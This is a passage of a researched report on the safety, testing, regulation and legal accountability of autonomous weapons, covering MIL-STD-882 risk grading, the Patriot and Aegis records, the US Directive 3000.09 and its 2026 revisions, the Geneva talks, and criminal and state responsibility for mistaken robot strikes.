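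Since no test can prove that a weapon is completely safe, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. American programmes use a standard called MIL-STD-882. An online catalogue lists the current edition, MIL-STD-882E with changes from September 2023, as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Under the standard, engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can and otherwise reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, with warnings and training as the least preferred options.

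Engineers grade each remaining hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is during the life of one item. The grades come from the standard's risk table. The figures are examples from an appendix, and programmes can adapt them.

| Likelihood over an item's life | Catastrophic, such as a death | Critical, such as a permanent partial disability | Marginal, such as lost working days | Negligible |
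|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Because hazards are rated over "an item's life", a drone's rating depends on how many flights it makes. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 2,000 chance per flight of killing somebody by mistake. A one-way drone flies once, so the hazard is "remote" and the risk "serious". A reusable drone that makes 400 flights has an 18% chance of such an accident during its life, so the hazard is "frequent" and the risk "high". But if each accident killed one person, 10,000 flights by either type would cause about five accidental deaths. Engineers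 who rate cheap one-way drones individually could easily underestimate the danger of the whole fleet.

The standard treats software differently. Engineers cannot reliably calculate from past data how likely a particular software function is to fail, so they grade software by how much control it has. *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on the standard, lists assessing software's contribution to risk as a mandatory part of the safety process. The table gives the five categories of control with examples, and the checks that apply if a failure could kill.

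| Category | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can detect a fault and intervene in time | A munition that selects targets without a radio link | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | An automatic gun whose supervisor has time to stop it | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: somebody or something else must complete the command | A drone that needs approval for each attack | The same, except for the code analysis |
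| 4. Influential: the software only informs decisions | A program that marks possible vehicles on a map | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | A program that orders spare parts | None |

(The standard's "semi-autonomous" category can include a supervised weapon that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would call autonomous.)

If a failure could kill, adding a supervisor to a category 1 weapon does not reduce the checks. This is sensible, since supervisors often notice faults too late. But if a person must approve the shot, the code analysis is no longer required, which is reasonable only if that person actually checks the target. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had to approve the shot, and they accepted the computer's mistake.

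A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious one goes to the more senior programme executive officer, and a high one to the top acquisition official of the service or agency. AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, from a guide to Pentagon purchasing, quotes a requirement that a representative of the weapon's users formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accidents or feedback later change the estimate, officials have to accept the revised risk again. The standard gives no similar role to anyone representing civilians, who may be the people a failing robot is most likely to hit.

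### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. His "normal accident" theory concerns systems that are complex and "tightly coupled". In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before people can work out what is happening.

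Scharre's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators found the closed valve only after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

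Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. For the Tornado, he counts three independent failures: the computer's identification, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and the person who approved the shot. If each failed once in 100 cases, all three would fail together once in a million.

But the failures were not independent. The British inquiry found that the missing IFF reply had helped the computer to classify the jet as a missile, and the crew had learned to trust the computer. Suppose the computer is wrong once in 100 cases, IFF gives no answer in one in 10 of those, and the crew then accept the mistake nine times out of 10. The combined rate is

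0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. That is 900 times the first estimate. Engineers who test each safeguard separately and multiply the results can be wrong by this much.

Normal accident theory explains why accidents keep happening better than it predicts how often they will happen. Any accident with some chance of happening will probably happen eventually, but knowing this does not help a commander choose between a weapon that fails once a year and one that fails once a century. The Tornado's loss was also less surprising than the theory suggests. Operational testing had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, as *Machine Failing* notes, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in crew training.

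Designers can loosen the coupling so that one mistake does not lead straight to the next. Scharre gives the example of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a person also checks each target before the system fires. A crew that approved every target would remove much of the benefit.

### Why Aegis crews had fewer accidents

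Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic. They point to groups such as American aircraft-carrier crews and nuclear submariners, who have run dangerous machinery for decades with few accidents. These groups listen to experienced members of any rank, study small failures, and put safety ahead of other goals.

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) tests this idea by comparing the Patriot with Aegis. The two systems do similar work. According to Montgomery's Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine* (2019), the Pentagon considered developing them together in the late 1960s. But by 2003 their crews used automation very differently.

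| | Patriot crews, 2003 | Aegis crews |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules for automatic fire? | Designers, years earlier | The ship's own crew, for each deployment |
| Who could activate automatic fire? | Operators could choose from a few modes | The captain, or an officer with the captain's written permission |
| How experienced was the decision-maker? | A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training made the decision in the Tornado case | One captain had 18 years of experience and three earlier Aegis ships |
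| How often did crews use the system? | Mostly in undemanding exercises | Every day at sea |

Aegis crews call their rules "doctrine statements". A rule might let the ship fire automatically at cruise missiles but require a person to act before it fires at aircraft. Officers begin writing the rules months before they sail. When the ship arrives, the crew activates the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether any local traffic would trigger a shot. A key-operated switch cuts the electricity that launches the missiles, so no software fault can fire one while the switch is off.

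Scharre watched a crew demonstrate this in a simulator. In manual mode, they identified a target and fired in under a minute. In the most automatic mode, the computer fired within seconds, but the crew still didn't trust it. It could fire only after an officer had turned the key, and he turned it back as soon as the missile had left. In a final run, the crew destroyed the simulated missile in flight.

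Scharre concludes that people can operate a complex weapon very reliably, but that this "doesn't come from testing alone". It also takes money, daily practice and leaders who worry constantly about accidents. Hawley told him that Army air defenders trained in a "sham environment" and that the Army was "too sloppy an organization" for the necessary rigour.

The evidence that Aegis rarely had accidents was weaker than it looked. Scharre wrote that there had been no accident like the Vincennes in nearly 30 years. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the rate is probably below one accident every 10 years. Those years also included little combat, and one captain told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active. When the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets in 2024, the regular practice that had protected Aegis crews had lapsed, and some of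 the equipment did not work.

Caution can also be fatal. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional attack in which supersonic missiles hit an American destroyer because its Aegis combat system is waiting for human permission to fire. She argues that relying on people to make up for a machine's errors becomes more dangerous as missiles get faster. The Aegis operators she interviewed distrusted the automatic mode partly because they did not fully understand how their own rules interacted. More practice could help with that, but they also distrusted it because radars missed real objects or detected ones that did not exist.

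Scharre's thesis, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, compares the two theories across more than 25 cases and concludes that normal accident theory fits fully autonomous weapons better. He gives three reasons: crews cannot get daily experience under realistic wartime conditions, an enemy interferes, and no person is there to respond when something new happens. The last reason seems the strongest, because the Aegis crews' record depended on people who constantly adjusted and restrained the machine. Once a drone flies off without a radio link, its crew cannot do that.

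### Listening to users too late

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both theories start too late, after a military has put the system into service. The Pentagon has usually bought software in a fixed sequence. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and soldiers try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

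Ding thinks this causes accidents because soldiers get confusing controls, nobody learns how they will use the system in practice, and the problems they find go uncorrected. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that concluded that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made in the early concept stage.

The Vincennes is a good test of his theory. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which was developing Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems during the Vietnam War. Jaffe recalls screaming at his boss about the indicator, but the display did not include it. He also says the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. In 1988 the Vincennes's crew, using Aegis, told their captain that a climbing airliner was descending.

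This fits Ding's theory well, because someone with combat experience asked for the missing information more than a decade before the accident. But the crew already believed that the airliner was a fighter, and seeing the correct altitude trend might not have changed their minds. Other Aegis crews used the same kind of display without shooting down an airliner. The poor display probably made the accident more likely, but does not fully explain it.

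Ding also examines three accidents and only one success, so his cases cannot show how much late feedback increases the risk. The success is flight-planning software that the US Air Force used during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the software, developers talked to its users and fixed it within 12 hours. A mistake could have left a plane without fuel support, but the software did not choose targets.

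Ding's remedy of frequent new versions based on users' comments also conflicts with the rule of three, because each version makes earlier test flights less relevant, even though it may remove faults that soldiers have found. A sensible compromise would be to involve soldiers early and change the design often before the final tests, then make as few updates as possible to the parts that select targets or fire. Ding himself doubts that constant updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

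### Weapons that keep learning

Today, developers usually train recognition software before release, and its internal numbers then stay fixed until they issue a new version. A drone that kept learning after approval could instead adjust those numbers after every mission. The rule of three would then no longer apply, because the 3,000 test flights would have measured an earlier version of the software.

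Suppose such a drone starts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 flights, and misleading experience raises the rate by 10% a week. After half a year it fails about once in 84 flights. A unit that flies 100 times a week would expect about one failure in the first 10 weeks even if the rate had not risen, so its soldiers would have little chance of noticing the change early. An army that flies 10,000 times a month could notice much sooner, because it would normally expect 10 failures a month, and 20 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But the army could detect the change this way only if all the drones change in the same way and somebody counts their failures.

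If each drone learned separately, the army would soon have thousands of different drones, none identical to the one it tested. If they shared what they learned, an enemy who taught one drone a false lesson could mislead them all. Inspecting the software would not reliably reveal such faults. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition software mistook patterns that looked like static or wavy lines for familiar objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Its developers could not have predicted these mistakes by reading the numbers inside the software.

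The safest option is to collect data in the field but let the software learn only in a laboratory, where engineers can test each new version before releasing it. This is slower, and an enemy may change tactics in the meantime. An army could also let a drone learn how to fly in strong wind but keep its target recognition fixed. Even then, the drone might fly well enough to reach places where nobody had tested its target recognition.

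### American testing since 2025

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent checks while buying more robots. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

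The armed services still run their own tests, so the cuts did not directly cancel any flights. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to accept an easy test, and it was this office that criticised the Fire Scout's reliability in 2011. With half the staff and no contractors, the office can examine fewer weapons closely. The cuts did not change the formal requirement for realistic testing, which Scharre (2023) quotes in his notes on the Pentagon's directive. The White House has since told the department to update that directive.

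The drone-boat accidents off California in the summer of 2025 show why realistic tests are worth their cost. Both times, people were nearby who could respond, and engineers improved the boats' controls after the first accident. The public cannot calculate a failure rate from the two accidents unless the Navy also publishes how many hours the boats ran and under what conditions.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes certifying AI weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract. ARI argues that by the time a weapon is in service, its design has largely determined how well people can oversee it. Early certification would make companies reveal known weaknesses while the Pentagon could still refuse to buy, which would address Ding's complaint that users find problems too late. But production weapons may differ from the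 prototype, and certification could not cover tricks that an enemy has not yet invented.

Armed forces can learn a weapon's combat failure rate only by counting failures in combat. An army that flies 10,000 drone sorties a month collects more data in 10 days than a test of 3,000 flights would. To count failures, however, the army needs to know what each drone hit, and drones that fly without a radio link may leave no record.

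## What do the rules require of human control and of safety?

Neither American policy nor any treaty generally requires a person to approve each target that a military robot attacks. The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires thorough testing and, for some weapons, the approval of senior officials, but it lets the amount of human control vary. International law protects civilians from every kind of weapon, but apart from its rules on mines, it has no rules written specifically for weapons that select their own targets. In November 2026 states agreed to start work on such rules but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

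### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its best-known sentence requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, according to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive does not settle, for example, whether the decision to switch on a ship's gun might be enough on the open sea, or whether a drone over a town might need a person's approval for every target.

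The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. It does not require a human "in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it. Yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who claimed in June 2026 that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe most American practice, though the Phalanx in automatic mode is an exception. Commanders could change that practice under the existing directive.

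The directive is more specific about when an attack must end. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. For example, if a commander sends a munition to search four square kilometres for 20 minutes and it finds nothing, it may not widen the search by itself. If its radio link is down, it has to end the search, because it cannot get an operator's input. This rule works for limits that the machine can measure, but it would not stop a munition that mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry after ten minutes, inside its search area.

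Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to counter it. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and test again after software changes. Operators need a display that shows which actions the machine will take and which it leaves to them. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 lacked this information.

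The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements. Tests should give "sufficient confidence", and an under secretary oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A drone could pass after 300 clean test flights or after 30,000, if the responsible officials were satisfied.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Three officials must agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer), and the under secretary for research at the first stage or the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that the design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the software, intended targets or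 intended surroundings later change substantially, the weapon may need both approvals again.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The table shows how the directive's criteria would apply to six examples if the American military were buying them.

| Weapon | Senior approval needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | The crew select every target |
| Drone with last-mile autonomy | No | An operator has already selected the target |
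| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against equipment, and somebody can stop it |
| Similar gun on an uncrewed boat, with a supervisor ashore | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Gun that fires automatically at people near a base while a soldier supervises | Yes | The exemptions for automatic fire cover only equipment as a target |
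| Munition that searches for enemy radars by itself | Yes | It is not defending anything nearby, and nobody supervises it |

The Patriot and Aegis both seem to qualify for an exemption from senior review, because operators supervise them and they defend against fast missile attacks. The speed of these attacks is a good reason to give a crew an automatic mode, but a weaker reason to exempt the design from a review that takes place long before any attack. The exemption also depends on what a weapon is meant to hit. In 2003 the Army's Patriots were meant to hit missiles, but they killed three airmen. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews.

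The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of any weapon for urgent military need, but cannot waive the testing requirements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. The Pentagon again declined to discuss individual weapons when DefenseScoop (2023) asked. The Pentagon must now report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so legislators may know more than the public does.

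The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which is that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Related guidelines from 2021 are only a memo, and the audit office's survey of ten AI projects suggests they have limited force. Four officials said their project's requirements were not in line with the guidelines. The division that teaches staff about them had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to WSKG's report on the survey.

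### How the American rules changed in 2026

Early in the year, the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, but Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, insisted on safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unprecedented. A federal court in California found one of these measures unconstitutional in August, and an appeals court upheld another in September, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

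In April, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon has not published the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and its story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter predicts a change from systems in which a person starts each action (in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It says that these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not provide them.

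This is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. A new weapon would still have to meet Directive 3000.09. But doctrine influences what officers practise and what they ask companies to build. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but that statement does not specify which decisions are critical.

The directive covers weapons, so it leaves out software that only proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Bad data can lead to deaths even when every robot works. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the Americans had listed the school as a military facility, apparently because their data was out of date. Neither NOTUS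 nor NDTV establishes that AI chose the target.

On 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive. It contains little detail about what the new version should change, but the directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers".

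That policy could make the rules stricter by requiring military AI to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. If the requirement applies to each flight, a drone that flies without a radio link would fail it, because nobody can monitor the drone. If it applies to the whole fleet, inspecting the results and correcting the software before the next launch might be enough.

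The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or substantially change military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault also has to wait for officials' approval before correcting it.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. Read literally, this requirement seems to exclude a drone that nobody can contact after launch. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures,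 unintended behaviour and near misses. These records would make it much easier to learn a weapon's failure rate in combat.

The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons. According to NOTUS, the draft still does not explain what human judgment would look like. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the act as not yet final.

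Two days after the committee finished, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the update. Gallego (2026) first asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire against American troops, whether caused by weapons or by advice from targeting software. He also fears that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allies or civilians so that the host country restricts American access to its bases. Decoys and false navigation signals make this plausible. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none about a week after sending the letter.

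Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and helped conduct the nine-country experiment on automation bias, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to protect the human role by law. The Patriot still had unreliable identification equipment in 2003, even though armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work.

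The 90 days ended on 3 September. IANS, an Indian news agency, reported that the Pentagon had not released the new directive by late September, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they could learn of a new version before the public does.

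### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Most countries are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary legal review before development and a second legal review before fielding.

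Lawyers who review a weapon ask whether any treaty bans it and whether its normal use would be indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. They need not ask whether a rifle can recognise a civilian, because the soldier does that. A munition that selects its own targets takes over part of this task, so the lawyers need to know how often it confuses civilian vehicles with military ones, and in what conditions. The answer can only be as reliable as the tests. If the software works well in open desert and badly in towns, a sensible reviewer would approve the munition only for use in the desert.

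Article 36 does not provide for inspectors or require states to publish their reviews. It also does not define how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. Russia was already using Molniya drones when a version appeared with a computer that could select targets. It is not publicly known whether Russian lawyers reviewed that version.

### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one of them can block a decision. They last adopted new limits on a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. (A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.)

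In September 2026, government experts settled the elements of a possible agreement. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft on the final day, according to a Washington Post investigation that IANS summarises. The table combines the Post's account with Human Rights Watch's, both as reported by IANS.

| Subject | What happened to it in the September text |
|---|---|
| Human control and judgment | Stayed in, as necessary for complying with international law |
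| Weapons that cannot operate within the law of war | Restrictions stayed in |
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | Taken out |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | Taken out |
| Ability to explain and trace the machine's choices | Taken out |
| Ethical considerations | Taken out |
| Design and development of the weapons | Taken out |
| Legal framework | Narrowed from international law to the law of armed conflict |

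The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" matters most for failures. The text still restricts a weapon that cannot comply with the law, but it no longer has a separate requirement for one that usually complies and sometimes fails in ways nobody can foresee.

The American position is odd, because Trump's June memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable", and Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to "function as anticipated". We can only guess at the reason, because the State Department did not answer the Post's questions. American diplomats may have accepted the goals but not an international duty that other governments could interpret.

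Deleting the part about tracing a machine's choices could also make accidents harder to investigate. Investigators found an unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, but they cannot count on finding one again.

The parties met again from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes a proposal from a coalition of 50 states under which experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and presented a draft that year. The United States wanted a five-year timetable. According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia delayed the start by objecting to the presence of the European Union and campaign groups, and later demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

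Shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, the conference settled for a weaker mandate. The mandate is for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The experts have two years and will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

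Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed to write something after 12 years of discussion, but any one of them can still stop it from becoming binding.

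### Is existing law enough?

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warns that armies are already testing and deploying such weapons. The groups want rules in place before using these weapons becomes established military practice.

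Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with that law. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can strike military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians, and if that is true, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

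Existing law already forbids soldiers to direct attacks at civilians or to launch a weapon that they cannot aim at a military target, whether a person or a computer guides it. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so the attack in Zaporizhzhia was probably unlawful under these rules. A new treaty would have helped only if Russia had joined and obeyed it.

The law does not specify how reliable a weapon must be, how long it may search, or whether anybody must be able to call it off. Commanders have to take all feasible precautions, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether an hour's search of a town satisfies that requirement. A treaty could be more exact. The 1996 rules on mines, for example, set maximum failure rates. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, no more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in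 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. States would find it harder to agree on such limits for drones, which are more complex than mines and whose failure rates depend on the weather, the surroundings and the enemy. Agreement would be harder still among governments that have just deleted the word "reliable".

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as willing states did when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says treaties can take as little as 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The United States, Russia and China joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still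 influence what companies sell and what allies accept, but it would not bind some of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

### Britain and the reported US-China understanding

A 2022 policy paper from Britain's defence ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate levels" in the American directive, the phrase allows the amount of control to vary. Britain does rule out weapons without such involvement, while the Pentagon's directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. The practical difference may be small, since a commander who sets a drone's area, time limit and kinds of target could count as involved.

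Britain did not back the 50 states' proposal in Geneva and preferred a non-binding agreement. RBC-Ukraine lists France and Germany alongside Britain, although both were in the coalition of 50 in October. They may have moved towards a compromise, as France was trying to combine binding and non-binding rules.

The American delegation in Geneva said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at their meetings in November. According to a Voice of America report that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. If "involved" means that a person approves each target, the United States has accepted more than its own directive requires. But the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia would meet the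 requirement if a person only has to decide to launch the weapon.

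## Who answers when a failing robot kills?

When a military robot kills the wrong person by mistake, courts often cannot convict anyone. The state that used the robot may owe compensation under international law, but the victim's family usually has no court where it can claim it.

Suppose a captain orders a search of four square kilometres for army lorries, and a sergeant launches a one-way drone to carry it out. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can call it off. Its software mistakes a farmer's canvas-covered lorry for a military one, and the drone hits it and kills the driver. The sergeant, the captain, the drone's manufacturer and the state all helped to cause his death. But Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing a death from being legally responsible for it. For the individuals, responsibility depends mostly on what they knew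 before the launch.

### Why a mistake is usually not a war crime

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Under customary law, which binds states without a treaty, recklessness is sometimes enough. Heller describes knowledge as being virtually certain that a crime will result, and recklessness as being aware that it could.

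The sergeant fits neither description if he honestly expected the drone to hit an army lorry. In Heller's example, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent. The same applies to a true malfunction, such as a jammed fin that steers the drone into a farmhouse, unless the people who launched it suspected this might happen.

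The army can still punish the sergeant for carelessness. American military law, for example, makes it an offence to fail in a duty through negligence. If he loaded the wrong target list because he skipped a check, he could be guilty of that offence without being a war criminal.

### When the launch itself may be a crime

The captain faces more legal risk if he knew how often the software was wrong. In the earlier false-alarm example, about 68% of the vehicles the software flagged were civilian. If he knew this and sent a drone that attacks the first vehicle it flags, a prosecutor could call that reckless. Recklessness of this kind might not satisfy the Rome Statute, because 68% is well short of virtual certainty. But if he sent ten such drones and their first alarms were independent, the chance that all ten would hit military vehicles would be about 1 in 78,000. He would then be virtually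 certain that at least one would hit a civilian vehicle.

If the captain had seen only the test-range result, in which 98% of alarms were correct, he could honestly have expected to hit an army lorry. The same order, with the same drone and victim, might therefore be a crime or a mistake depending on which figures the officer had seen. This gives officers a reason not to ask for better figures.

Knowing about earlier accidents also counts as knowledge of the risk. Heller thinks that an operator who keeps using a weapon he knows has behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance, especially if its behavior violated the law of war. It is less clear how many accidents are enough, since the law sets no number. Every weapon fails sometimes, and one wrong hit in 10,000 flights would not make the next launch reckless in any ordinary sense.

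Somebody at the company may have known more than the soldiers did. In one of Heller's examples, an autonomous weapon kills police officers because it confuses their uniforms with military ones. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. He concludes that involving many people can make it easier to find someone responsible, because only one of them needs to have known. But a person normally aids a crime that somebody else commits, so if the soldiers did not know about the fault, it is hard to say whose crime the programmer aided.

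### What command responsibility adds

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures. If the sergeant had deliberately put civilian lorries on the target list, and the captain found out and did nothing, both could be guilty.

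Command responsibility does not apply if the drone made a mistake, because no subordinate has committed a crime. The drone itself cannot commit one, since it cannot form a criminal intention. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons, lists further obstacles: a commander may be unable to stop such a weapon in time, and nobody can punish it afterwards.

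Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's mistake puts a commander on notice about other robots of the same model. It probably should if the robots run the same software and so share its faults. But commanders are not liable merely for failing to look for information, so if an army does not circulate accident reports, most of them could lack the knowledge required for liability.

Until the first warning arrives, robots could repeat an unlawful attack without anyone being criminally responsible. Heller replies that the same gap exists when human soldiers make honest mistakes, so critics would have to show that autonomous weapons make more such mistakes. This is a good answer to the claim that robots create a new kind of impunity, but it is less reassuring about scale, since a shared fault can affect many drones at once.

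### The state does not need a guilty soldier

A state breaks international law if its conduct breaches one of its obligations, and its conduct includes what its armed forces do. The driver's government would therefore not have to show whether the sergeant, the captain or an engineer was to blame. Human Rights Watch is pessimistic about holding individuals responsible, but accepts that assigning responsibility to the state that used the weapon would be relatively easy.

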